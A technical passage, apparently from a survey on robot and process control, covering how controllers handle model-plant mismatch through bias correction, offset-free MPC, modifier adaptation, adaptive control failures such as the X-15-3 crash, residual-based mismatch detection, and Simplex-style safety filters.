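| 7.9 pixels | 55 | 23.0 | 14.8 |
| 13.7 pixels | 56 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
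| 22.3 pixels | 45 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 28.7 pixels | 44 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

When the block coasts 3 pixels further, the learned planner succeeds a third less often. At 13.7 pixels or more, frequent replanning no longer gives a clear advantage, partly because so few successes remain. Each new plan is still made as if the block will stop when the pusher does.

Zhang and colleagues also tested rules that trigger a new plan when, for example, the measured state departs from the predicted one. Several of these rules did better than replanning equally often at random times. But none completed clearly more tasks than replanning at the steps where the same rule had triggered on a different task, so the rules' advantage probably came from replanning more often in the first ten steps.

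### Bias correction

The first industrial MPC systems already corrected their predictions with the latest error, as Pannocchia, Gabiccini and Artoni recount in *Offset-free MPC explained* (2015). The method is easiest to follow on a system that settles before each measurement. Let its real output be y = ku, while the model predicts mu, and let r be the target. After applying u, the controller computes the bias b = y − mu. It adds b to its next prediction and chooses the input u′ for which mu′ + b = r. Substituting for b gives

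u′ = u + (r − y)/m.

The remaining error e = r − ku then becomes

e′ = r − ku′ = e − (k/m)·e = (1 − k/m)·e.

| k/m | Each update multiplies the error by | Error over four measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 |

The error shrinks whenever k/m lies between 0 and 2. Overstating the gain in the model therefore only slows the correction, by however much it is overstated, but if the real gain is more than twice the model's, the corrections overshoot further each time. Halving each correction would fix the second case, since 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25. It wouldn't fix the third, where the model's gain has the wrong sign, as can happen with a neural network, because smaller corrections would only make the error grow more slowly.

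### Offset-free MPC

Adding a constant to the predicted output works only for systems that are stable without control. In an unstable system, the model's uncorrected state moves further and further from the real one. Kenneth Muske and Thomas Badgwell in 2002, and Gabriele Pannocchia and James Rawlings in 2003, set out a more general method for linear models. They add a disturbance d to the model and assume that it stays constant:

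x⁺ = F(x, d, u), d⁺ = d, ŷ = H(x, d).

At every step, the controller does the following.

1. It compares the measurement y with the prediction ŷ.
2. It uses the difference to adjust its estimates of both the state and the disturbance.
3. It finds the steady state that meets the target if the estimated disturbance persists.
4. It plans towards that state and carries out the first action.

After the boat's first miss, the disturbance estimate is 0.2. The planner then chooses u = 10 − x − 0.2, which takes the boat to 10 meters.

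If the system settles, the disturbance estimate has stopped changing, which can happen only if the prediction error is zero. The input that meets the target in the model then also meets it in reality. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) adds the condition that the cost must be lowest when the tracking error is zero. If the boat's cost also penalizes any use of the motor, the planner will let the boat drift a little to use the motor less.

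The model generally needs as many disturbances as there are measurements. Pannocchia and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor with three measured quantities, two of which had targets. After its inflow changed, the reactor became unstable when the model had disturbances on only those two quantities, but returned to both targets when the model had three disturbances. Their proof assumes that the system reaches a steady state, and they acknowledge it is very hard to establish when this happens.

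### When the slopes are wrong

Removing the bias is enough if the controller is given a target. A controller that has to find the cheapest operating point also needs an accurate model of how the cost changes with the input. Suppose running a factory dryer at setting u costs J(u) = 1 + 1.5(u − 3)² per hour, while the model predicts Ĵ(u) = (u − 2)². The controller chooses u = 2, where the predicted cost is 0 and the measured cost is 2.5. Adding 2.5 to the model makes the prediction exact at that setting, but it raises the whole curve by the same amount, so the predicted minimum stays at u = 2, while the true minimum, a cost of 1, is at u = 3.

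Pannocchia and colleagues prove that MPC with a disturbance estimate can reach the best operating point, but they assume the model error is the same constant at every operating point, which rules out errors in slope. In a 2024 lecture, Pannocchia says reaching the best operating point takes further correction terms, which in principle require the real system's gradients.

Refitting the model's parameters does not necessarily help either. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) explains that alternating between refitting and optimizing can settle at the wrong point if the refitted model still has the wrong slope there.

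Modifier adaptation corrects the slope directly. Alejandro Marchetti, Benoît Chachuat and Dominique Bonvin developed it in 2009 for real-time optimization, in which engineers repeatedly adjust a plant's operating point to lower its cost. At the current setting uₖ, the method measures the real slope J′ and computes the modifier

λ = J′(uₖ) − Ĵ′(uₖ).

It then minimizes Ĵ(u) + λ(u − uₖ) to find the next setting. The dryer's settings proceed as follows.

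| Setting | Real slope | Model slope | Modifier λ | Real cost | Next setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.375 | 2.75 |
| 2.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 | −2.25 | 1.094 | 3.125 |

The distance to the best setting halves and changes sign each time, just as the error did under bias correction with k/m = 1.5. Convergence now depends on the real curvature divided by the model's, which is 3/2 here. If this ratio exceeded 2, the settings would move away from the optimum. *On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks* (Bunin, 2013) shows that without constraints the basic method is a simplified trust-region method, and uses this result to design a version that converges.

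The method also corrects the predicted values and slopes of any limits the plant has, such as a maximum temperature. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) explains that with the right modifiers, any point where the method settles satisfies the real plant's optimality conditions, even though the model remains wrong elsewhere.

*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) calls estimating the real slopes "the tricky part". The simplest way is to run the dryer at u and at u + h, and divide the difference in cost by h. If each measured cost has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the slope estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.14/h. With h = 0.1, that is 1.4, enough to shift the next setting by 0.7. With h = 0.5, the shift is only 0.14, but the estimate averages the slope over a wide interval,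 so the method settles near 2.75 instead of 3.

Each further input needs at least one extra run per update. Crosby and colleagues searched over robot plans of 60 numbers, so each update would need 60 extra runs from the same starting state. An engineer can make repeated small changes to a dryer that runs for months, but a robot often gets only one attempt.

### Corrections in latent space

Some controllers already add disturbance estimates to models with latent states. *Handling plant-model mismatch in Koopman Lyapunov-based model predictive control via offset-free control* (2020) added one to a Koopman model, which maps the measured state to a latent state with linear dynamics, and tested it on a simulated reactor. *DeePC vs. Koopman MPC for Pasteurization* (2026) adds one to a Koopman model whose mapping is learned by a neural network. According to *Offset-free Nonlinear MPC with Koopman-based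 Surrogate Models* (2025), the disturbance can also be a vector in the latent space. These process-control problems have explicit measurements and numerical targets, unlike the problem of controlling a robot from camera images.

In *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on the published LeWorldModel. A simulated two-joint arm had to reach a pose shown in an image, while the environment added a hidden constant bias to every action. After each action, the method draws 256 candidate biases and uses the world model to predict where each would have taken the arm. It averages the candidates, giving more weight to those whose predicted latent state is close to the encoding of the new image. The planner then includes this average in its rollouts.

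The arm succeeded in 0 of 20 trials with replanning alone, and two tube-based robust planners also scored 0. With the estimated bias, it succeeded in 19. This is strong evidence that a latent prediction error can contain a usable correction, but the conditions were favorable. The planner solved all 20 tasks when no bias was applied, and the method started with the information that the disturbance was a bias in the actions. Zhu and colleagues also require disturbances to change slowly and to affect something the robot measures.

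*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) examines when an error measured under one action applies to another. Suppose a robot takes action a in latent state z and reaches z⁺. If μ is the world model's prediction, the estimated outcome of a different action a′ under the same disturbance is

μ(z, a′) + [z⁺ − μ(z, a)].

This method applies industrial bias correction in latent coordinates. On four simulators, the uncorrected models explained 38–46% of the variation in what the other action would have done. Correcting the latent features raised this to 73–94%, and correcting physical quantities read out from them raised it to 86–96%. Neither correction required retraining.

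The correction fails when the disturbance scales the command. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80% of each command. A command of 1 moves the robot by 0.8, so the bias is −0.2. For a command of −1, the corrected model predicts −1.2, but the robot moves by −0.8. The correction has doubled the error from 0.2 to 0.4. Contacts also cause problems, because the disturbance can determine whether the robot touches an object.

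For the correction to help in later steps, the disturbance must also persist. If the disturbance is independent noise at each step, with variance σ², subtracting the last error from the next one raises the error variance to 2σ², so the correction makes predictions worse.

All these methods still take the slopes from the model. If the model predicts that a grasp will succeed and it misses, a constant correction lowers the predicted height of the cup equally for good and bad grasps, so it doesn't help the planner choose between them. Modifier adaptation, which uses slopes measured on the real system, doesn't seem to have been tried in latent space. *AdaJEPA* (2026) can change the slopes by training on each new transition, but this requires updating the model while the robot runs.

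### The limits of feedback

Correcting with late measurements can do harm. Suppose a controller uses bias correction with an exact model, k = m, but treats the previous measurement as the current one. The error then follows e(t+1) = e(t) − e(t−1), which gives 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats forever. Comparing each measurement with the prediction for the same moment avoids the oscillation, but can't detect anything that has happened since the measurement.

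Most simulations of learned planners leave out the time that planning takes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, apply each plan in the same step in which they compute it. In the test of LeWorldModel, planning took about half a second per decision, while the simulated environment advanced in steps of 0.02 seconds.

Delay is most dangerous in systems that are unstable without control. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, explains why with a result by Hendrik Bode. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω. For a linear loop whose controller and hardware respond only up to some finite frequency,

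∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π·Σp,

where the integral runs over all positive frequencies and the sum over the growth rates p of the unstable motions. In a stable system the sum is zero, so if feedback reduces disturbances at some frequencies, it must amplify them at others. Instability adds to the amplification.

Real hardware follows commands accurately only up to some frequency Ω, so the amplification has to occur below Ω. Even if the controller spreads the amplification evenly over those frequencies, S is at least exp(πp/Ω). For a stick of length L balanced on a hand, p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and a person's Ω is about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. The smallest possible amplification is then 2.2 for a stick of 1 meter, 4.2 for 30 centimeters and 12 for 10 centimeters, which is why short sticks are hard to balance.

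Stein recommends that Ω be at least ten times p. For the experimental X-29 aircraft, with p = 6 and Ω = 40, the ratio was only about 6.7, and it flew only because the authorities relaxed the usual stability requirements. Stein also estimates that a computer updating 80 times a second can handle signals up to 30 to 40 radians per second. At that ratio, a planner that replans twice a second could handle about 1 radian per second, and by the factor-of-ten rule it should control only systems whose errors take about 7 seconds or more to double. The error of a falling 1-meter stick doubles in 0.2 seconds, so a robot balancing one needs a faster controller underneath the planner.

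Actuator limits further restrict what feedback can correct. If x⁺ = 1.2x + u and u must stay between −1 and 1, no controller can bring the state back once x is above 5. A prototype of the Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989. According to press reports that Stein cites, its control laws became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

Feedback also can't correct an error that the robot doesn't measure. If a camera is misaligned by 1 centimeter, the controller removes the error in the image and leaves the gripper 1 centimeter from the cup. Similarly, a planner that measures its progress in latent space can't correct a difference that the encoder discards.

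Even when bias correction would eventually converge, its first action may do damage that later updates can't undo. With k/m = 1.5, the correction halves the error at every update, but the first action overshoots the target by half. In a dryer, the overshoot wastes some fuel. A gripper that closes on an egg with one and a half times the intended force may break it before the first measurement arrives.

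## Updating the model while the system runs

Bias correction shifts a model's predictions by a constant without changing its slopes. An adaptive controller changes the model's parameters, or its own gains, while the system runs.

Suppose a worn motor moves a robot by 0.8 for each unit of command u, while the model's estimate b is 1. After each measured move y, the controller sets

b ← b + ½u(y − bu).

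With u = 1, the estimate goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825, and approaches 0.8. The model then also predicts the right result for a command of −1, where bias correction doubled the error.

However, the rule changes b no matter what caused the error. If a current also carries the robot forward by 0.2, a command of 1 moves it by exactly 1, and the estimate never improves. If the command is 0, the rule leaves b unchanged.

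Some adaptive controllers estimate a model in this way and compute their actions from it, while others adjust their gains directly, without a model. The two best-known failures of adaptive control involve gains, but their causes also matter for controllers that estimate a model.

### The loss of the X-15-3

In thick air, a small movement of the X-15 rocket plane's tail surfaces turned it sharply, but near the edge of space the same movement did almost nothing. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, therefore had a self-adjusting controller, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. It needed no measurements of the air and no accurate model of the aircraft, and pilots preferred it to fixed gains for flights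 out of the atmosphere.

The MH-96 could set the gain wrong because other things affected the signal it monitored. Electrical noise and turbulence resembled an oscillation, so the gain fell too low. Large commands could saturate the electronics and mask a real oscillation, so the gain rose too high. On two flights, pitch control used all the available movement of the tail surfaces, which also controlled roll, and the aircraft briefly could not be controlled in roll.

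On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to a peak altitude that NASA gives as 266,000 feet, or 81 kilometers. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Malfunction lights came on, and the nose drifted to the right. Adams switched to manual control of the thrusters but apparently forgot to turn off the MH-96.

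At 10:34:01, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down in a steep dive. After another 7 seconds, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only fatal accident of a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

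Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that turning off the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. But they trace the start of the accident to the electrical fault and also blame ground control, which kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise describes a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures.

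In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to reproduce the flight in simulation. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading and went into a spin, and the adaptive gain began to oscillate. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never recovered from the spin.

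A modern adaptive controller that accounts for the limits of the control surfaces completed the same simulated flight. Dydek and colleagues conclude that it would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe, but a simulation of one assumed fault can't establish that. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious, describing how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

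### A stability proof that real systems break

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several other adaptive controllers stable, assuming that the designer knows how many lags the system has. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed what can happen when that assumption fails.

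In their best-known example, the designer assumes that the system obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u, without knowing the two numbers. The output y should follow a reference model, dy_M/dt = −3y_M + 3r, where r is the target. The controller applies u = k_r·r − k_y·y and adjusts its gains by

dk_r/dt = −γ·e·r and dk_y/dt = γ·e·y, with e = y − y_M,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. With k_r = 1.5 and k_y = 1, the output would match the reference model exactly. The stability proof uses the quantity

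V = ½e² + [(k_r − 1.5)² + (k_y − 1)²]/γ.

If the assumed equation is right, V changes at the rate −3e². It can never increase, so neither the error nor the gains can grow without limit.

The real system also contains the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which acts much like two extra lags of 0.07 seconds each. With constant gains, the loop stays stable for any k_y from 0 up to about 17, but two ordinary inputs make it unstable when the gains adapt.

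One target that makes the loop unstable is r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t), which oscillates quickly. At this frequency, the real system responds half a cycle late. The part of the reference model's output that moves in step with the target has 0.03 times the target's swing. At the starting gains, k_r = 1.14 and k_y = 0.65, the real output moves in the opposite direction, with 0.07 times the target's swing. The update rule raises k_r to correct this, but a higher k_r makes the output swing further the wrong way. The constant part of the target makes k_y rise along with k_r until the loop becomes unstable.

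The other input is a constant target, r = 2, with a disturbance of 0.5 sin(16.1t) in the measured output. Once the output has settled, the error e is roughly the disturbance n, and the measured output is about 2 + n. The update of k_y then depends on

e·y ≈ 2n + n².

The first term averages to zero, but the second is never negative, so k_y keeps rising. This pulls the output slightly below its target, which makes k_r rise too. A constant target requires only that 2k_r = 1 + 2k_y, so both gains can keep rising while the average output stays close to the target.

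This is parameter drift. With γ = 1, k_y rises by about 0.06 per second at first, then faster as the loop amplifies the disturbance more. By this approximation, k_y passes 17 after about 80 seconds.

Rohrs and colleagues proved that the update rule can have infinite gain, because it multiplies two signals and adds up the result over time. If both signals contain the same frequency, the sum can grow without limit. So the small-gain theorem can't guarantee stability, however small the neglected dynamics are. They concluded that the algorithms of the time could not "be used with confidence in practical designs".

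The journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), appeared with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström because the work had caused so much debate. Åström's analysis of the examples emphasized that their inputs contained too little information to determine both gains. A slowly varying target, for which the simple model is nearly right, would have helped keep the gains steady. His objection to the inputs is fair, but a controller that has to hold a constant temperature gets similarly uninformative inputs for most of its working life.

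### Bursting

Drift in the model's estimates can also correct itself and start again. A controller for the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) might estimate the two coefficients as a and b and apply u(t) = −(a/b)x(t). The loop is stable as long as a/b lies between 0.2 and 2.2.

While the state stays near zero, the measurements are mostly noise, and the estimates drift. Many estimators also discount old data to track changes in the system. If each measurement loses 1% of its weight per step, the informative data from startup keep only 0.7% of their weight after 500 steps near zero.

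Once a/b passes 2.2, the state swings from side to side with growing amplitude. These large movements are informative, so the estimator soon corrects a and b. Good control then keeps the system quiet, which removes the data that kept the estimates accurate, and the drift begins again. Control engineers call these episodes bursting.

Whether a burst does damage depends on how far the state moves before the correction. It may move too far for the actuators to bring it back.

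### Remedies from adaptive control

During the 1980s and 1990s, engineers developed several defenses. The table applies them to the example with the constant target.

| Remedy | How it would work here | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead zone | Stop updating while the error is below 0.6, just above the disturbance | Smaller errors remain, and a larger disturbance restarts the drift |
| Bounded parameters | Keep k_y between 0 and 5 | The designer must know a safe range in advance |
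| Added excitation | Vary the target slowly, at about 1 radian per second | The output moves when it should hold still |
| Slow updates | Make γ ten times smaller, so that instability takes over 13 minutes | Drift continues, and the controller adapts more slowly to real changes |
| Switching among fixed models | Use the controller designed for whichever model has recently predicted best | No model in the collection may fit |

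Bounding the parameters protects best in this example, because 5 is far below the limit of 17. But a designer who doesn't know about the extra lags has no reason to choose 5 instead of 20. Fixed models can't drift, but the controller must wait a minimum time between switches, or noise could make it switch back and forth rapidly.

Other remedies add a damping term to the update rule. Nguyen, at NASA, applied such a rule to the Rohrs example. When the system is linear and adaptation is very fast, the adapted loop also behaves linearly, so engineers can analyze it with ordinary linear methods. The damping strength still has to suit the kind of uncertainty in the system.

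### World models that learn from their own planner

If a world model trains on its planner's runs, the planner determines which data the model receives. A kitchen robot that opens only light drawers for a month records nothing about heavy ones, but each update may still change its predictions for them, because the network uses many of the same weights for both. The prediction error on recent data can keep falling while this happens.

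Learning from the planner's own runs also corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. When the model overrates an action, the planner tries it, and the failure provides data for a correction. But the planner avoids good actions that the model underrates, so it may never collect the data that would correct those errors.

World models have two advantages over classic adaptive controllers. Developers usually update world models between runs, which leaves time for tests, and can keep old recordings in the training data so that informative experience continues to inform the model.

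*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) also limits what an update can change. Its method, SimDist, trains a complete world model in simulation, including networks that predict reward and long-term value. On the real robot, it updates only the latent dynamics. The frozen encoder turns each new observation into the latent state that the dynamics should have predicted. The reward and value networks, which are also frozen, therefore keep receiving latent states similar to those they were trained on.

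SimDist was tested on a robot arm that inserts pegs and attaches table legs, and on a four-legged robot that walks over foam and a slippery slope. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, it typically scored about twice as high as the best competing method. On one held-out run over the slope, updating the model reduced its latent prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019. The model had predicted that the robot's foot would hold, but after the update it predicted the slip, and the planner chose different steps.

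When Levy and colleagues also updated the encoder, the robot could no longer do the task at all, because the frozen reward and value networks did not work with the changed latent states. Updating the value network made the robot lose skills it had learned in simulation. SimDist also depends on broad initial training. In simulated tests, training on the same amount of data from expert runs alone cut the success rate for inserting pegs from 90% to 10%.

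A frozen value network can become inaccurate when the dynamics change, because long-term value depends on them. A fast stride may be worth less on a slippery slope than it was in the simulator, and better predictions of the next few steps don't correct the network's estimate of its long-term value. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the reward and value networks can limit further improvement. Qu and colleagues had little success in driving until they updated the predictions of reward and collision risk as well as the dynamics.

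*AdaWM* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) chooses at each step whether to update the model or the driving policy. It compares the model's prediction error on new transitions with a multiple C of the distance between the current policy and the original one. If the prediction error is larger, it updates the model. Otherwise, it updates the policy. Both updates change only a small set of weights that combine fixed components, which limits how much the networks can change.

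The system first learned right turns in the CARLA driving simulator and then had an hour to adapt to each new task. The table gives the percentage of trips completed without a collision.

| New task | No update | Policy only | Model only | Alternating | AdaWM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundabout | 40 | 72 | 60 | 52 | 82 |
| Right turn, dense traffic, another town | 32 | 63 | 48 | 50 | 66 |
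| Left turn, moderate traffic | 28 | 61 | 68 | 60 | 72 |
| Left turn, dense traffic | 35 | 61 | 63 | 58 | 70 |

Every kind of update helped, and which simple strategy worked better depended on the task. The evidence for AdaWM's selection rule is weaker. These results use C = 5, and with C = 2 AdaWM did no better than the best simple strategy on any of the four tasks. The rule also departs from the theory behind it, which uses the policy's distance from the best policy for the new task. The algorithm instead measures how far the policy has moved from the original, which is zero at the start even if the original policy is completely wrong for the new task.

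Neither method has been tested under the conditions in which adaptive controllers burst. SimDist adapted for half an hour at most and AdaWM for an hour, while both still had much to learn. Drift would be more likely after weeks of successful, repetitive work. Retraining the model on a gradient planner's runs made CEM much less successful on PointMaze, which supports part of the parallel. But this damage came from one round of training rather than a repeating cycle of drift and recovery. To look for such a cycle, developers could let a robot learn for weeks and regularly test it on tasks it no longer encounters.

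### When to update, freeze or go back

An update is justified when prediction errors are larger than usual, recur under varied actions, and remain after bias correction. For the worn motor, testing commands of both 1 and −1 would distinguish wear from a current. The engineer should then update the smallest part of the model that can explain the errors, and mix old recordings with the new ones. That part is probably the dynamics if the floor has become slippery, or the encoder if someone has replaced the camera. After updating the encoder, the engineer must also check every network that uses its latent states.

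Updates should stop while the robot is barely moving, an actuator is at its limit, or a sensor or power supply may be faulty. The robot can keep recording, but the engineer should inspect the data before training on it. Otherwise the model may learn to predict the fault, much as the MH-96 adjusted its gain to electrical noise.

Tests of a new model should include a fixed set of older tasks as well as current ones, with enough trials to tell a real decline from chance. A fall in success from 90% to 80% could easily be chance with 50 trials per model, but probably isn't with 200.

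If the new model does worse, or the planner's actions begin to oscillate, the engineer should restore the last version that passed its tests. The encoder, dynamics, reward and value networks must be restored together, along with any policy trained on them, because a network from one version may give wrong outputs on latent states from another. If the robot itself has changed, for example because a motor has worn, the earlier version will be wrong too, and the robot should move slowly until a new one has passed its tests.

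## Detecting mismatch in operation and switching to a fallback

Restoring an older model or slowing a robot down helps only if someone notices in time that the current model is no longer accurate. The earliest evidence is usually in the residuals, the differences between measurements and predictions. Residuals are never exactly zero, so an alarm needs a threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but delays detection.

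### A residual test worked by hand

Suppose a model predicts a boat's position one second ahead. Its errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 meters. Then a current starts pushing the boat an extra 0.1 meters every second.

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds three standard deviations, or 0.3 meters, in either direction. With a correct model, the chance of this is 0.27% per second, so there is a false alarm about every 6 minutes. Once the current starts, the chance rises to 2.3% per second, and the alarm comes after 44 seconds on average.

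A cumulative sum finds a small, lasting error sooner because it adds up the evidence. With the residual e in standard deviations, the monitor computes

S ← max(0, S + e − 0.5)

every second and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. A second sum, which uses −e, covers errors in the other direction. While the model is correct, the subtraction keeps pulling S back to zero. With the current, S grows by 0.5 per second on average.

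| Test | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single residual | 3 | 6 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Single residual | 4.4 | about 1 day | 50 minutes |
| Cumulative sum | 5 | 8 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Cumulative sum | 10.2 | about 1 day | 21 seconds |

At the thresholds that give one false alarm a day, the single-residual test detects a sudden error of 0.5 meters in 1.4 seconds on average, while the cumulative sum takes nearly 3 seconds, so it makes sense to run both.

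These figures assume that successive errors are unrelated and that nothing else corrects the prediction. In offset-free MPC, the disturbance estimate soon accounts for the current and the residual returns to zero, so the engineer has to watch the estimate as well.

For a latent world model, the residual can be the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next camera image. This distance can reveal errors that ensemble disagreement misses, such as those on the slippery floor in the block-pushing experiment. But the robot can compute a residual only for an action it has already taken.

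### Performance benchmarks for MPC

A large residual can come from an unusual disturbance as well as from a stale model. To distinguish the two, Harrison and Qin, in *Discriminating between disturbance and process model mismatch in model predictive control*, check whether the errors of the filter that estimates the state are correlated over time. If the filter is working optimally, successive errors are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the number of steps over which the correlation lasts helps identify the cause.

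Engineers also compare a controller's performance with a benchmark. In the best-known method, which Thomas Harris proposed in 1989, they divide the lowest output variance any controller could achieve by the measured variance. Suppose an input takes two steps to affect the output, and a random shock of variance 1 adds its full size to the output at first, 0.8 of it one step later, and 0.64 of it the step after that. No controller can remove the first two effects, so the lowest possible variance is 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. If the measured variance is 3.28, the ratio is 0.5.

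The original index applies only to systems with one input, one output and no constraints, whose dynamics do not change. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, propose a broader comparison for MPC. The engineer lists features of the controller's behavior, such as its cost, its margins from the constraints and the size of the disturbances, and records them over a period of acceptable performance. If μ is their average and Σ their covariance, the distance of new features z from this baseline is

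T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose heat demand and cost in a heating network have a correlation of 0.9. On a cold day, both may be 1.5 standard deviations above average, which gives a T² of 2.4. If demand is 1.5 standard deviations below average and cost is 1.5 above, T² is 45, although neither value is unusual on its own. T² is also 45 if demand is high and cost is low by the same amounts, so the alarm can go off because the network is running unusually well.

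When T² passes its threshold, Mallick and colleagues first adjust the controller by reinforcement learning on data from normal operation. They re-identify the model only if T² stays too high, because re-identification requires experiments that disturb the system and may even involve disconnecting it.

### Finding the faulty input-output pair

An MPC model may contain dozens of input-output pairs, and re-identifying all of them takes up production time. Kano, Shigi and colleagues describe a Japanese survey of 305 MPC applications in *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch from Routine Operation Data*. Responding to deteriorating performance accounted for 33% of the maintenance problems the survey recorded.

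Correlating each output's residual with each input can point to the wrong input, because the controller computes all its inputs from the same errors and so tends to move them together. Badwe, Shah and colleagues, in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*, use partial correlation to separate the inputs' effects.

1. Choose a period in which the targets changed often.
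2. Estimate the part of each input that the target changes caused, leaving out the controller's reactions to disturbances.
3. From one input, subtract whatever the other inputs can predict.
4. From one output's residual, subtract whatever those same other inputs can predict.
5. Correlate what remains of the two. A correlation too large to be chance indicates a fault in that pair.

In one simulation with three inputs, the model understated the first input's effect on the first output by half. The ordinary correlations between that output's residual and the three inputs were −0.63, 0.29 and −0.88, which would have led an engineer to suspect the third input. The partial correlations were 0.38, 0.05 and 0.08, with the largest for the first input, where the error was.

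Badwe and colleagues then applied the method to a kerosene unit at a Suncor plant in Alberta, where the MPC's performance had deteriorated. The system had 3 inputs and 7 outputs, and the method found two faulty input-output pairs. One linked the reboiler's outlet temperature to a pressure valve, and the other a reflux flow to a level valve. An independent re-identification from the same data found the same two faults and showed that the model had the wrong signs for these gains. The unit's operation had changed considerably in the two years since the controller was installed.

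The target changes are essential because without them the inputs respond only to the residuals, and any correlation between the two reflects the controller rather than the model's error. Recordings from the old controller, which always applied u = −0.7x, were uninformative for much the same reason.

*Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch Using Stepwise Method for Model-Based Control* notes that a pair with a small partial correlation may still have serious mismatch, too. Kano and colleagues instead select the past inputs that best explain each residual, then repeat the selection while adding increasing amounts of artificial noise to the residual, so that only inputs with a large effect are still selected. On a simulated distillation column, the two faulty pairs scored 5.15 and 0.93, while no other pair scored above 0.03. The method needs no special tests, but the targets also changed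 during this simulation. Olivier and Craig (2013), in *Model-plant mismatch detection and model update*, used partial correlation to find the faulty part of a simulated ore mill's model and then updated it.

### Simplex and the point of no return

Diagnosis can take hours, and something has to control the system in the meantime. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an architecture called Simplex for this purpose. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly verified stands by. At every step, a decision module checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the complex one carried out its next action, and switches to the simple one if not. The safety argument depends on the simple controller and the decision module, so nobody has to verify the complex controller. Sha's standard example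 is the Boeing 777, whose backup control laws came from the older 747.

The module has to switch before recovery becomes impossible, which may be long before anything looks wrong. With u limited to between −1 and 1, no controller can bring the unstable system x⁺ = 1.2x + u back once x is above 5. Suppose the system fails when |x| exceeds 8. At x = 6 it has not failed, but even the strongest correction takes it to 6.2, then 6.44, and past 8 at the seventh step.

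Reachability analysis computes where this point of no return lies. A state is safe if it isn't a failure and at least one available action leads to another safe state. Let ℓ(s) be the margin to failure, negative once the system has failed, and let f(s, a) be the next state. Then

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts optimally from state s onward. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable. In the example, the margin is ℓ(x) = 8 − |x|, and V is negative wherever |x| is above 5.

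A safety filter applies this test to each action a that a planner, a policy or a person proposes:

- if V(f(s, a)) > ε, carry out a;
- otherwise, carry out the action with the highest V(f(s, a)).

The small margin ε allows for delays and numerical errors. At x = 4, the filter allows u = 0 because the next state is 4.8. It replaces u = 0.5 with u = −1 because u = 0.5 would lead to 5.3.

### Safety filters in latent space

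Standard methods compute V on a grid of states, which becomes impractical beyond about six dimensions. They also need a formula for failure, which is hard to write for a bag of candy that is about to spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model for f and a classifier trained on labeled images for ℓ, then approximates V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The resulting filter works with any source of actions, unlike SLS², which builds its safety limits into the search for a plan.

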